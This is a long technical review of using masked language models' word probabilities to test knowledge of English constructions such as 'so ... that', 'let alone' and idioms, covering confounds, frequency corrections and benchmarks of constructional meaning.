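The threshold works when replacing the original word would make the sentence ungrammatical. In idioms and the conative, other words are usually grammatical too ("Join the group", "He kicked over the ball"), so even a perfect model of English might score below 0.78 on them.

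The "so" result still doesn't answer Leivada and colleagues, who wanted a threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Nearly all the sentences in the "so" test are grammatical, and the score separates them by whether the other words that could fill the gap would also be grammatical.

The formula also compares only variants with a word in the gap, because the mask symbol indicates that something belongs there. In epistemic sentences, the most natural alternative to "so certain" is often just "certain", but the formula never includes it. The score measures how much probability the model gives "so" relative to other words, given that there is a word. It can therefore be high even if most writers would use no word there.

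### Adding up the grammatical words

Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that language models almost always write grammatical sentences but do not separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability. Their own formula suggests an explanation. A grammatical sentence may be less probable than some ungrammatical sentence, but there are so many grammatical sentences that together they have nearly all the probability. Sentences drawn at random from this distribution will therefore almost always be grammatical.

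The same reasoning suggests that a better score for a gap is the total probability of all the words that would be grammatical there. This total doesn't depend on which message the writer probably had in mind, as long as each of these words expresses some message grammatically. In the example with "certain", "so" scores only 0.2, but "so", "very", "quite" and "almost" together score 1.

When only one word is grammatical, the total probability of the grammatical words is that word's global affinity. This is the main reason to trust global affinity in fixed slots and to distrust it elsewhere. For the open slot of the comparative correlative, Rozner and colleagues did something close to adding up the probabilities of the grammatical words when they measured what share of RoBERTa's likely predictions were comparatives. The drawback is having to decide which words are grammatical, which is easy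 for comparatives, since most end in "-er", but much harder for a gap that almost any noun could fill.

### What the score takes for granted

A high global affinity is evidence that a model has learned a grammatical requirement only under certain assumptions:

1. The rest of the sentence determines the construction. "I was ___ happy that I cried" fits two constructions, so the score of "so" partly reflects which of the two meanings the model considers more likely.
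2. The other words are improbable because they are ungrammatical. They could also be grammatical words that people rarely have a reason to write in that context, and the score is the same in both cases.
3. The model's probabilities are close to those of the language. If they aren't, a high score may be a quirk of the model, and a low one may only mean that it had too little training.

The "so" test does fairly well on these. Adjectives like "big" make the construction clear, and the affective and epistemic sentences act as a control. If RoBERTa gave "so" a high probability only because the word is common before adjectives, the probability should have been high in those sentences too. Most of the other tests have no such control.

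How much the sceptics' objections matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. Rozner and colleagues mainly argue that the statistics of English contain enough information to learn constructions from. That argument only requires the model's probabilities to follow the grammatical distinction, and the model doesn't need a separate notion of grammaticality. Lan and colleagues use models in much the same way, though they reach a more pessimistic conclusion about other patterns. The difference between likelihood and correctness is a much more serious problem for the claim that RoBERTa knows English grammar as a speaker does, because a speaker can recognise "splat" as a possible but unlikely word, while a single probability doesn't separate those two judgments.

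### Comparing the score with people

Whole-sentence probabilities correlate with human judgments of grammaticality, but Rozner and colleagues acknowledge in their BabyLM paper that no one had yet directly compared masked models' affinity scores with human behaviour. Their first study came closest with its comparison to Cory Shain's ratings of phrases like "day after day". But Shain was the only rater, and the ratings were for whole sentences, so an unnatural word outside the phrase could have lowered them.

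Hu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect agreement. If a masked model's predictions were fully consistent, the difference between the log scores of "so" and "very" in a gap would equal the difference between the log probabilities of the two complete sentences. Hu and colleagues found that such differences between sentences correlate with human ratings. However, they found this in left-to-right models, and it may not carry over to RoBERTa.

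Researchers could compare a model with people directly in two ways. They could ask people to fill the gap in "It was ___ big that it fell over" and check whether the share who write "so" matches the model's probability for that word. They could also ask people to rate the sentence with "so" and with "very", and check whether larger differences in ratings go with larger differences in the model's scores. A model that matched people's ratings but not their word choices would have learned which words are grammatical but not how often people use each of them. If it matched only their word choices, it would be good at guessing the missing word, but its scores would be poor evidence of grammatical knowledge.

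## When is the score high without a construction, or low despite one?

RoBERTa gives "hardware" a probability of 0.92 in "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", though no rule of grammar requires that word. "Grocery" would also be grammatical, only less likely, because people seldom buy hammers at grocery stores. When Rozner and colleagues hid the other words in turn, they found that the prediction for "hardware" depended mostly on "hammer".

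RoBERTa puts so much probability on "hardware" because the context mentions a hammer. One could argue that "hardware store" is a construction of its own, since speakers probably remember it as a unit. But "grocery store" is just as familiar, so familiarity can't explain the high probability.

A control context that changes the topic but keeps the grammar can expose this kind of error. If Alice buys a cabbage instead of a hammer, the probability of "hardware" should fall sharply. Replacing "fell over" with "won a prize" in "It was so big that it fell over" should leave the score for "so" high, because the clause needs "so" whatever the result was.

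### Related words nearby

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, measured how much a single related word can sway a masked model. Psychologists had found that people respond faster to a word such as "pilot" just after a related word ("airplane") than after an unrelated one ("table"). Misra and colleagues took 2,112 such sets of three words. They hid the target in ordinary sentences from short stories and put one of the other two words in front, as in "airplane. I wanted to become a ___." The effect of the related word is

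$$F = \log_2 P(\text{pilot} \mid \text{airplane}, C) - \log_2 P(\text{pilot} \mid \text{table}, C)$$

where $C$ is the sentence with the gap. An $F$ of 1 means that "pilot" is twice as probable after "airplane" as after "table". Comparing two added words is fairer than comparing "airplane" with nothing, because putting any stray word in front of a sentence may change the prediction.

Putting a related word before the sentence usually raised the target's probability when the sentence left the gap open. The effect was largest in "the last word of this sentence is ___", where almost anything fits, and it shrank as the sentence narrowed the choice. When the sentence left few plausible answers, the related word often lowered the target's probability. With "meteorite" in front of "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", BERT's large version gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78. With "pork" in front,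 "bacon" dropped out of the top five predictions, and the most probable word was "eggs", at 0.20. Misra and colleagues also recount an example from Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, in which BERT completes "Platonism is named after ___" with "Cicero" when "Cicero?" is placed before it.

A related word can therefore raise or lower global affinity. False positives are most likely in open gaps, where grammar restricts the choice of word least. The "so" test should be less prone to them, because the grammar of a causal excess sentence leaves hardly any choice. But these experiments mostly tested nouns, verbs and adjectives, such as "sofa" and "anger", so they don't show how much a sentence's topic can affect the probability of "so" or "let".

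### Repeated words

Exact repetition is a much stronger cue. In *When More Becomes Less*, Han-yu Wang (2026) wrote a noun 1 to 30 times, followed it with "The word I keep thinking about is ___", and recorded the probability of that noun in the gap. For the base version of ModernBERT, a recent masked model, the average probability reached 0.67 with three copies and then fell to 0.37 with 30. The large version peaked at 0.40 with one copy.

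Wang then removed the 30 copies or replaced them with other words. With no copies, or with 30 copies of "table", the probability of the original noun was below 0.001 in all four models tested this way. A list of words related to the noun raised it only to between 0.012 and 0.031. In the large ModernBERT, the related words raised the total probability of the noun's synonyms to 0.316, but raised that of the noun itself only slightly.

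A person would probably repeat the noun after such a prompt too, so copying it is not a mistake, but it is a problem for tests of phrases like "day after day". When a researcher hides one noun, the other is still visible two words away, so a general tendency to copy nearby nouns could produce a high score without any knowledge of the construction. RoBERTa does not always copy the visible noun, since it gave "ire to ire" almost no probability, but Rozner and colleagues had no control for copying.

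A control for copying would be easy to add. In "He read manuscript after ___", the missing word is very likely "manuscript". Putting "the" before the visible noun rules out the construction, so "He read the manuscript after ___" should end in something like "dinner". If "manuscript" also scored high there, the model would be copying.

### Familiar phrases used literally

A common phrase can be easy to complete whether it is used literally or as an idiom. In RoBERTa, "nuts and bolts" scored almost as high when it meant actual hardware as when it was figurative, and "in black and white" averaged 0.90 when literal and 0.92 when figurative.

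People also seem to treat such phrases alike. Rambelli (2023), in *Are Frequent Phrases Directly Retrieved like Idioms?*, compared human reading times and neural language model probabilities for idioms, common literal phrases and rare literal phrases. Both readers and models processed idioms and common literal phrases similarly.

A high score for literal "nuts and bolts" is correct if any frequent phrase counts as a construction, but wrong if the score is meant to indicate figurative meaning. Rozner and colleagues used it for the second purpose on idioms, and such false positives help explain their modest AUC of 0.71.

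Sometimes a high score comes from a familiar phrase other than the one being tested. "Play the field" (to keep one's romantic options open) had an average score of 0.22 in figurative uses and 0.42 in literal ones. Many of the literal examples were about "playing fields", a common phrase with a different grammar. Requiring the exact wording in both sets of sentences would remove those cases.

### Correcting for word frequency

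Frequent words start with an advantage. A model with no information about a gap would still give "the" a probability of about 0.05, because roughly one word in 20 of English text is "the". It would give a rare noun perhaps 0.00001. Pointwise mutual information removes this head start by dividing a word's probability in context by its overall frequency and taking the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w; c) = \log_2 \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

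Robert Fano described the measure in 1961, and Hoover and colleagues trace its use on word pairs to Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks in 1989. Here it compares a word with its whole context.

| Overall frequency of the word | Probability in context | Ratio | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 18 | 4.2 bits |
| 0.00001 | 0.9 | 90,000 | 16.5 bits |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | 6.6 bits |

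The same score of 0.9 corresponds to 4.2 bits for the common word and 16.5 bits for the rare one, because the context had to raise the rare word's probability much more.

In the last row, a rare noun with a probability of only 0.001 gets more bits than a common word at 0.9, though the model gives 99.9% of its probability to other words. This is because pointwise mutual information measures how much the context raises a word's probability, not whether the context requires the word. A word with a frequency of 0.05 scores at most about 4.3 bits, which it reaches at a probability of 1. Fixed slots mostly hold common words such as "so", "the", "with" and "at", so ranking all the words in a text by this measure would push many of them down the list.

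The correction also doesn't change the AUC when every score belongs to the same word. In the "so" test, it would divide all the probabilities by the same number, which leaves the order of the sentences unchanged. The correction matters when a test pools different words, as the idiom test does.

### Choosing a baseline

Dividing a word's probability by its overall frequency is not always appropriate. For example, "so" is much more common before an adjective than elsewhere, and a researcher measuring what the "that" clause contributes should allow for this.

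Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem with multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. They found that in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are left-to-right models, estimates of an answer's probability without context "vary wildly", because the models aren't trained to produce them. So they divided instead by the answer's probability in a short neutral context. For "The bar closed because it was 3 AM", they divided the probability of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because" by its probability after "because" alone.

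On these cause-and-effect questions, correcting for how common an answer is raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2%. The correction also helped on most of the other datasets, but it lowered accuracy on easy school science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. Evidently, it can remove useful information.

For a masked model, the neutral context could be "It was ___ big", without the "that" clause. Another option is to keep the sentence and mask the suspected cue. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) describes a version of this that Kurita and others developed in 2019 to measure social bias. It divides a word's probability in "___ is a [cue]" by its probability when the cue is also masked. For "hardware", the cue would be "hammer". Hoover and colleagues' measure for pairs of words uses the same calculation. A large result means that the prediction depends heavily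 on that cue.

### Comparing named rivals

A researcher can also avoid estimating a baseline by comparing the word with a particular rival in two contexts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives these probabilities:

| Context | "so" | "very" | "so" divided by "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was ___ big." | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| "It was ___ big that it fell over." | 0.96 | 0.01 | 96 |

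Adding the "that" clause multiplies the ratio by 192, an increase of 7.6 bits. How common "so" and "very" are before "big" affects both rows equally and cancels out. The change also shows how the clause affects the choice between the two words, which the grammar is supposed to settle.

Comparing a word with rival words can introduce other biases. In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) tested masked models with short passages. One begins with "The stronger you are, the faster you are" and a matching statement that weaker people are slower. It then describes Terry as stronger than John and masks the word that compares their speeds. The researchers compared the probabilities of "faster" and "slower" in that position. They were testing whether the models understood meaning, but they also checked what else could affect the choice.

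When the two adjectives in the opening statements were swapped, "slower" became the right answer. A model that used the statements would have changed its choice and stayed correct. But between 73% and almost 100% of the answers, depending on the model, switched between right and wrong, so the models mostly chose the same adjective regardless of the statements. The order of the statements also affected accuracy, especially for BERT. Its large version was right 37% of the time when the wrong adjective was nearer the gap, and 67% when the right one was.

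Weissweiler and colleagues then divided each adjective's probability by its average in five control contexts. They tried three kinds:

| Control context | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.9% | 55.7% |
| Opening statements removed | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Different names in the last sentence | 47.2% | 65.1% |
| Unrelated adjective for Terry and John | 44.0% | 69.5% |

These accuracies are for the harder passages, where the wrong adjective is nearer the gap. The choice of control changed accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and one control lowered BERT's accuracy. A corrected score therefore needs checking with more than one control context. It is safer still to make each rival the right answer in half the test sentences, so that a fixed preference for one word cannot be mistaken for grammatical knowledge.

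### Constructions that the context does not trigger

RoBERTa gives both words of the rock band's name high probabilities in "My favorite band is Green Day" but low ones in "My favorite is Green Day". The name is present in both sentences, but the second doesn't mention music, so when "Green" is hidden, "Christmas" would fit "My favorite is ___ Day" just as well.

Rozner and colleagues found the same thing with an idiom for dying. They tried three sentences:

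- "The old man kicked the bucket"
- "The old man finally kicked the bucket"
- "The old man finally kicked the bucket and the funeral is tomorrow"

"Kicked" and "bucket" scored high only in the sentence that mentioned a funeral. A person reading "The old man kicked the bucket" can tell that he died because both words are there. To compute the score, the researcher has to hide one of them, and "The old man kicked the ___" could end in "ball" or "door". Hiding the word removes part of the evidence for the idiom, so a low score in a short sentence doesn't show that the model doesn't know the phrase.

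The remedy is to add a trigger that fits the meaning of the whole phrase but has no connection with its separate words, and measure how much the score rises. Funerals have little to do with buckets outside the idiom "kick the bucket", so if mentioning a funeral makes "bucket" more likely, the model has almost certainly learned that the idiom is about death. Mentioning a mop and a leaking roof would also raise the probability of "bucket", but only through word association, as "hammer" raises the probability of "hardware".

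### Several good answers

The probabilities of all the words that could fill a gap must add up to 1, so each acceptable word lowers the probability left for the others. When "at" is hidden in "He kicked at the ball", RoBERTa's suggestions include "out" and "over" as well as "at". We would therefore expect a good model of English to give "at" a low score in such sentences.

Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition when the competing wordings are different ways of giving the same answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they changed "USA" to "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability. Hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A.", so most of the probability for the right answer went to more common names that weren't among the options.

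The original word's score alone cannot separate free choice from ignorance. Here are two invented models filling the gap in "He kicked ___ the ball":

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| at | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| over | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| around | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| out | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| ungrammatical words | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| **Total for grammatical words** | **1.00** | **0.35** |

Models A and B both give "at" a global affinity of 0.30, but Model A spreads its probability over words that fit, while Model B puts most of it on words that don't. Adding up the probabilities of all the words that fit reveals the difference.

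The most probable word in the gap is a useful first check. Misra and colleagues used its probability to measure how tightly a sentence constrains the gap, and found that it correlated strongly (−0.89) with entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. If "at" scores 0.02 and some other word scores 0.95, the researcher should look at that word. If no word scores above 0.1, many words may fit the gap, or the model may be failing to predict the ones that do. Only the total probability of the suitable words can distinguish these cases.

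A high total still doesn't show that a model has learned the conative, the pattern in which "at" marks an attempt that may fail. The model could have learned only that words like "at" and "over" follow "kicked". A better test would compare verbs. English allows "She hit at the vase" but not "She broke at the vase", so a model that has learned this difference should give "at" a much lower probability after "broke" than after "hit". This comparison would work even if "at" never scored above 0.5.

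### A rival from another construction

Adding up the probabilities of all suitable words doesn't help with phrases like "day after day", because only a repeat of the first noun fits the construction. In "automation after automation", RoBERTa gave the second noun a probability of only 1.7% because it predicted a date there. Once that noun is masked, the sentence can be completed without the construction.

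Rozner and colleagues report another low score that they don't explain. In a sentence about the film industry that "measures a movie's performance rating by rating", the two nouns scored 65% and 1.5%, though Cory Shain gave the sentence the top mark for naturalness. A likely but untested reason is that, with the last word hidden, the sentence can be read as measuring a "performance rating" by some criterion, so "genre" or "age" would fit.

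A better test here ignores the dates and compares the probability of "automation" with that of nouns that would make no sense in the gap, such as "furniture" and "weather". If "automation" is far more probable than these, the model may still have learned that the noun repeats. The version with "the" before the first noun would then show whether the model was merely copying. At 1.7%, "automation" could easily be hundreds of times as probable as "furniture", but a threshold of 0.78 would not show this.

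### Cues that make each other unnecessary

Local affinity, which measures how much a prediction changes when a second word is hidden, can help explain why a score is high, but it can miss a link when another word gives the same clue. In "My favorite band is Green Day", hiding "band" changes the predictions for "Green" and "Day" a lot. In "I saw my favorite band, Green Day, in concert", Rozner and colleagues found that the link to "band" seemed to disappear. Either "band" or "concert" is enough to suggest a band, so hiding only one of them makes little difference.

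Invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that "Green" and one rival word share all the probability.

| Hidden besides "Green" | Probability of "Green" | Local affinity |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.95 | |
| "band" | 0.93 | 0.001 bits |
| "concert" | 0.93 | 0.001 bits |
| "band" and "concert" | 0.05 | 0.71 bits |

Anyone who hid one word at a time would conclude that neither cue mattered, though together they account for nearly the whole prediction.

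Hiding words in groups fixes this, but there can be many groups to test. The sentence has eight words besides "Green", which make 28 pairs and 255 possible groups of any size. That is manageable for one short sentence, but the number of groups roughly doubles with every extra word. In practice, the researcher would have to guess which words act as cues and hide those together. That guess requires some knowledge of the construction, so the method is better for checking suspected cues than for finding unexpected ones.

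Local affinity can also be high for reasons unrelated to any construction. In Rozner and colleagues' plot of the hardware sentence, which has "she bought" instead of "bought", "Alice" and "she" affect each other because they refer to the same person, and "hardware" and "hammer" because they belong to the same topic. The plot also contains links that grammar explains, such as the one between the past tenses "went" and "bought", and a reader cannot distinguish the two kinds of link from the numbers alone.

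A mismatch with a standard grammatical analysis can still point to a real construction. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) built trees from a related measure of dependence between words. In one sentence, the measure linked "or" to "either", while the linguists' tree linked "or" to one of the words it joined. The paper attributes this to a difference in what counts as dependence rather than a failure to estimate it. Someone looking for constructions would want to find the link between "either" and "or".

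### Searching ordinary text

Rozner and colleagues concluded that their scores probably can't be used to start from raw text and list all the constructions a model has learned. Affinity can be high without a construction, as in "hardware", or low despite one, as in "Green Day".

There is also a statistical obstacle, which would remain even if such errors were fairly uncommon. Most words in ordinary text are not in the construction a researcher is looking for, so a small share of errors among them can swamp the true cases. Take 1,000 words, of which 5% are true cases, and suppose that 90% of the true cases and 20% of the others score above the threshold. (All these figures are invented.)

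| | Words | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 45 |
| Other words | 950 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 235 |

Only 45 of the 235 words that pass are true cases, or 19%. With the same classifier on a curated set of equal numbers of true cases and non-cases, 82% of the words that passed would be true cases. The AUC would be the same for both sets because it doesn't depend on how many words of each kind there are. For 90% of the passing words in the ordinary text to be true cases, the share of non-cases that pass would have to fall from 20% to about 0.5%.

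The "so" test is too small to show whether RoBERTa would meet that standard. With the corrected labels, the test produced no false positives, but only 93 sentences could have produced one. If the false-positive rate were really 3%, a set of that size would still have about a 6% chance of containing none. At that rate, with 97% of the true cases passing, only 63% of the hits would be correct in a text where 5% of the candidates were causal excess.

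Those 93 sentences also all contained "so ... that". A search through every "so" in a text would also find "and so on", where "so" is probably just as predictable as in "It was so big that it fell over". The test did not measure how often such cases would occur.

Narrowing the search first makes the score much more useful. In the hand-checked American sample, 44 of 100 occurrences of "much less" were true uses of the construction. If a researcher searched for that phrase and then applied the invented classifier above, about 78% of the hits would be correct, compared with 19% for the search through all words. Someone would still have to read the hits to remove the false ones, and read a sample of the rejected sentences to estimate how many true cases the score missed.

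## Does a high score show that the model knows what a construction means?

"Alone" is almost the only word that fits the gap in "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let ___ a huge one". To predict it, a model must have learned that "alone" follows "let" in that position. It doesn't have to understand the implication that a huge rock is harder to lift than a tiny one. Swapping "tiny" and "huge" would make the sentence absurd, but "alone" would still be almost the only word that fits.

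A construction pairs a form with a meaning. In Charles Fillmore's analysis, "let alone" puts two things on a scale, with the second further along it than the first. "Much less", "not to mention" and "never mind" work in much the same way, and linguists call all four paired-focus constructions. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Wesley Scivetti, Ethan Wilcox, Nathan Schneider, Kanishka Misra and Leonie Weissweiler tested 36 models on the form and meaning of these phrases. Twelve were masked models, so the researchers could also calculate global affinity for those.

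### How the meaning test works

1. Give the model the sentence "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one."
2. Compare the probabilities of two follow-ups, "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and the same sentence with "harder".
3. Do the same again with "or" in place of "let alone".
4. Count the answer as correct if "let alone" favours "easier" more strongly than "or" does.

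The third step is there because anyone who knows about rocks would choose "easier" without reading the first sentence. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one" implies nothing about which is harder, so the model's preference after "or" should reflect only its knowledge of the world. Let $T_+$ be the plausible follow-up, $T_-$ the implausible one, and $S_c$ the first sentence with connecting phrase $c$. The model's preference is

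$$\Delta(c) = \log P(T_+ \mid S_c) - \log P(T_- \mid S_c)$$

and its accuracy over $k$ pairs of sentences is the share in which the construction increases that preference:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta_i(\text{let alone}) > \Delta_i(\text{or})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Guessing gives 50%. For masked models, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the word that differs, here "easier" and "harder". Two invented models show what counts as a success:

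| Model and first sentence | "easier" | "harder" | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, with "or" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | |
| Model A, with "let alone" | 0.75 | 0.05 | 15 | Correct |
| Model B, with "let alone" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | Wrong |

Model B still gives "easier" the higher probability, but "let alone" has lowered the ratio, so its answer counts as wrong. The test ignores the size of the change, so a rise from 3 to only 3.01 would have counted as correct.

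The researchers wrote 198 templates and filled them with suitable nouns and adjectives to make about 3,500 pairs for each construction. They varied the order of the two objects and made "easier" the right answer in some sentences and "harder" in others, so a general preference for the more common word would not help the model. The range of meanings is narrow, though. Of the 198 templates, 112 use the scale from bad to good, 60 from small to large, 24 from ugly to beautiful, and only two from dim to bright.

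### High affinity, low accuracy

These are the results for "let alone" in seven of the masked models. Ettin is a recent family of models all trained on the same text. The number in each name is how many parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) the model has.

| Model | Global affinity | Tests of form | Test of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.999 | 89.8% | 48.9% |
| BERT-large | 0.999 | 59.4% | 41.0% |
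| RoBERTa-base | 0.998 | 93.3% | 51.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.996 | 82.8% | 71.7% |
| Ettin-68M | 0.998 | 88.3% | 29.3% |
| Ettin-400M | 0.990 | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Ettin-1B | 0.995 | 89.2% | 65.6% |

BERT-base gives the words "let" and "alone" probabilities close to 1 but does no better than chance on what they mean. Ettin-400M has the lowest affinity in the table and the highest accuracy on meaning. Of the 12 masked models, the six with an affinity of 0.998 or more scored between 29% and 52% on meaning, and five of the other six scored above 65%. But every model had an affinity of at least 0.987, and differences of a few thousandths are too small to interpret, so a slightly lower affinity shouldn't be taken as a good sign. When all the models give a word a probability close to 1, that probability can't be used to rank them on anything else.

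The mismatch is just as clear where affinities vary more. BERT-large gave the words of "not to mention" an average affinity of 0.999 but scored 49.7% on the phrase's meaning, while Ettin-400M gave them a lower average, 0.925, and scored 95.9%.

Ettin-68M's score of 29.3% is strange, because a model that treated "let alone" like "or", apart from random variation, would score about 50%. Ettin-68M did respond to "let alone", but usually in the wrong direction, and it isn't clear why. Scoring the whole follow-up sentence instead of one word gave a similar result, 31.4%.

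Bigger models generally did better on meaning. Most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance. The best model, the 12-billion-parameter version of the left-to-right model Pythia, scored 98.9% on "let alone". But individual results are erratic. Ettin-1B did much worse than Ettin-400M, although it is larger and was trained on the same text, so a single model's score may be partly due to luck in training.

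### The rest of the grammar

BERT-large also did badly on the tests of form. These tests compare "let alone" with an ordinary conjunction in three patterns that only the conjunction allows:

- joining two full clauses ("I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone I couldn't lift a huge one")
- dropping the negation ("I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one")
- moving both objects to the front ("A tiny rock, let alone a huge one, I couldn't lift").

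A model passes when the change lowers the probability of the "let alone" sentence more than that of the other sentence. BERT-large passed 59.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So a global affinity of 0.999 for a phrase doesn't even guarantee that the model has learned where the phrase can go.

The 59.4% warrants some caution. The large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT all did worse on these tests than the base versions, while the smallest GPT-2 got a perfect score. It would be odd if knowledge of the grammar of "let alone" declined with model size, so the tests may partly measure something else.

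An earlier experiment adds to that suspicion. The tests come from *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), in which Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues trained small left-to-right models on 100 million words. In one version, they removed every sentence that contained "let" or "alone" from the training text. The resulting model still passed the negation test 62.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing under their stricter scoring. They suspect that "and" is slightly less natural in negative sentences, which would help a model pass without knowing anything about "let alone".

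They also removed only the 2,312 sentences containing the paired-focus construction, leaving other uses of "let" and "alone" in place. The model then passed the three tests of form between 92% and 98% of the time. It had evidently learned how "let alone" behaves from related patterns, without any examples of the construction. A masked model trained on the same text would have had no examples showing that "let" and "alone" go together in this construction, so it might well give the phrase a low affinity and still treat it correctly when it appears.

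### Form first, meaning later

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* tested 19 copies of Pythia-12B, saved at different points in its training, to find out when models learn the construction's form and when they learn its meaning. Accuracy on form peaked early, and accuracy on meaning rose much later. From one copy to the next, gains in meaning had almost no correlation with gains in form, but they had a moderate correlation (0.48) with gains on questions about physical relations between objects. This suggests that a model needs to know something about physical objects before it can use "let alone" to compare them.

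A model might therefore pass the meaning test using only what it has learned about rocks, if "let alone" just makes it rely more on learned facts about size and weight. The researchers checked this with reversed sentences such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". The writer of this sentence must believe that tiny rocks are harder to lift, so "let alone" should now make the false follow-up more probable than "or" does. Pythia-12B improved on the reversed sentences at about the same time as on the sensible ones, though it ended up somewhat less accurate on the reversed ones. Two Ettin models improved on the sensible sentences early in training and on the reversed ones only much later. For part of their training, they seem to have handled "let alone" only where it agreed with what they had already learned about the world.

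This order of learning is a problem for anyone who wants to use these models as stand-ins for children, because construction grammarians hold that people learn form and meaning together. But the meaning test is harder than the tests of form because it requires an inference that they don't: a model has to connect "let alone" with a scale and then apply the scale to a new sentence about lifting. Part of the delay may be the time it takes to learn the skills needed for the harder test.

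### Earlier failures

Weissweiler and colleagues had already found, in 2022, models that could recognise a construction but apparently not use it. They studied comparative correlatives, which are sentences like "The stronger you are, the faster you are". They trained simple classifiers on the vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa, to tell real comparative correlatives from sentences such as "The harder two fight the cats", which reorders the words of a real one. On sentences from the web, the classifiers were right at least 80% of the time from the middle layers onwards. But when the models had to work out whether Terry was faster or slower than John, most were near chance, and the researchers concluded that they had found no evidence of understanding.

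That conclusion looks too pessimistic for RoBERTa-large. After the correction that used an unrelated adjective, it scored between 69% and 78% on three versions of the task. In one version the right and wrong adjectives had swapped roles, so a fixed bias toward "faster" can't explain the result. The model seems to have partly grasped the meaning, as it did with "let alone". Weissweiler and colleagues describe their test as only a lower bound on what a model understands.

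Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether "so ... that" sentences entail the same sentences without "so". Affective sentences, such as "I was so happy that I was freed", do, and so do epistemic ones. Causal excess sentences do not. "I was so happy that I cried" does not entail "I was happy that I cried", because without "so" the crying becomes the reason for the happiness. The models got about 90% of the affective and epistemic sentences right but fewer than 10% of the causal excess ones. Always answering "entailment" would score 100% and 0%, so the models were doing little more than giving that answer every time.

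This is weaker evidence about global affinity than it may seem. RoBERTa predicted "so" correctly, but three other models misjudged the entailments, and nobody had shown both results in a single model. The models also date from 2023 or earlier.

For "let alone", Scivetti and colleagues tested meaning with sentences such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", followed by a statement that one of the two pairs is more expensive. A model had to answer correctly with the colours in both orders to get credit, so guessing would score 25%. Their models scored 4.9%. The models gave the two follow-ups almost equal probability, so a slight bias, such as one towards a particular colour, could have decided most answers. GPT-4.1 scored 94% when asked the same items in a prompt, so the items can be solved.

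The 2026 researchers, three of whom had worked on the sunglasses test, criticise it for its arbitrary contrasts. Nothing about red and black suggests a scale of price, and a model might understand "let alone" when the contrast is between a tiny rock and a huge one but not when it has no such clue. The objection is reasonable, and the high scores of some medium-sized models on the new sentences support it, but it probably doesn't explain the whole failure. One of the 36 models, OPT-125M, has the same basic design as the sunglasses models and is only slightly larger, but it trained on 180 billion tokens of text, about 1,800 times as much. It scored 50.8% on the new sentences, so better test items and more text were not enough for a network of that size.

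The paper's abstract also reports that models trained on only as much language as a child encounters fail every meaning test. But all 36 models in its results were trained on more than that, at least 3 billion tokens each. The sunglasses study and a second benchmark are better evidence for the claim.

### Nine constructions at once

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) is a benchmark of about 43,000 pairs of short passages covering nine constructions. Both passages in a pair give the same example of a construction, followed by a statement about it that is right in one passage and wrong in the other. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", for instance, the right statement is that Gianna provided the receipt and the wrong one is that Nancy did. A model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the right version. On a sample of 896 items, the majority of three human readers chose the right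 version 96.65% of the time.

Models trained on 10 or 100 million words scored close to 50%, although the best model of that kind gives "let alone" a global affinity of about 0.94. RoBERTa-large averaged 67.4%. Even Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did poorly on some constructions, while GPT-5 got most of them right. But GPT-5 had an advantage because Oba and Sugawara had used it to write the example sentences.

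They also followed two versions of another model, OLMo 2, through training. By about 50 billion tokens, the models chose the grammatical sentence in roughly 80% of a standard set of minimal pairs, and hardly improved after that. Their scores on CxMP kept rising slowly until the end of training. The models improved in the same order as Pythia, but on a wider range of constructions.

The results for two of the nine constructions deserve some scepticism. For sentences like "He kicked at the ball", readers had to say whether the action succeeded, and their majority answer matched the official one only 68% of the time, so a model that fails on these items may be no worse than a person. The "let alone" items use sentences like "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", which are as arbitrary as the sunglasses example. The majority answer was nearly always right, but all three readers agreed on only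 66% of the items, so people evidently find these sentences harder too.

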